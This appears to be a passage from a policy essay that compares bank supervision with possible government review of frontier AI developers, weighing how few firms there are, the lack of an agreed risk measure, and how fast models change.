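Unlike banks, AI developers are few, have no agreed way to measure the risk of their models, and work with models that change faster than a yearly review can follow. Each of these differences strengthens some parts of the argument for bank-style review and weakens others.

| Difference | Makes these premises stronger | Makes these premises weaker |
|---|---|---|
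| Few firms | Supervisors can get the information and have the skill | Supervisors can compare developers and will use discretion well |
| No agreed measure of risk | Review should start from the developer's own assessment | Supervisors can challenge the assessment and compare developers |
| Fast change | Review should start from the developer's own assessment | Supervisors have the skill and can correct mistakes in time |

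Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI development. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Giving each of six AI developers a team of 20 would take only 120 people, and each team could get to know its company well. But with so few companies to compare, a supervisor can't easily tell an unusual practice from a bad one. Each company also matters more to the economy and to politicians, which makes it harder for the supervisor to be strict.

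**No agreed measure.** AI risk has no agreed measure, but this difference from banking is smaller than it looks. Tarullo points out that an environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney, but nobody can observe whether a bank has a 1% chance of failing. Capital ratios are substitutes for that probability, and banks learn to exploit them. When an early version of the Basel rules required no capital for credit lines of up to a year, banks offered many lines that lasted just under a year. Supervisors are there to notice such workarounds, so the lack of a good measure is partly a reason to have them.

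Bank supervisors can check their substitute measures against a long record of defaults and failures, but AI supervisors would have very little such history to use. Without an agreed measure, it is natural to start with the developer's own reasoning, but a supervisor who doubts that reasoning has little to check it against.

According to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, bank supervisors have traditionally planned their work annually, through a manual and bureaucratic process that carries over most priorities from the previous cycle. Mehta expects AI capabilities to change over weeks to a few quarters. The faster capabilities change, the sooner a regulator's own expertise goes out of date and the more it depends on what developers know.

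A supervisor needn't wait for the yearly review. Large banks already send some reports daily or weekly, and Bennett suggests that an AI supervisor could receive data directly from a developer's monitoring systems. Mehta proposes tightening controls as soon as a model crosses a preset threshold. But faster data wouldn't necessarily lead to faster decisions. SVB's supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement that they never delivered. If major AI releases come about every 110 days, as a source cited by Gomez and colleagues estimates, a developer could release two new models in that time.
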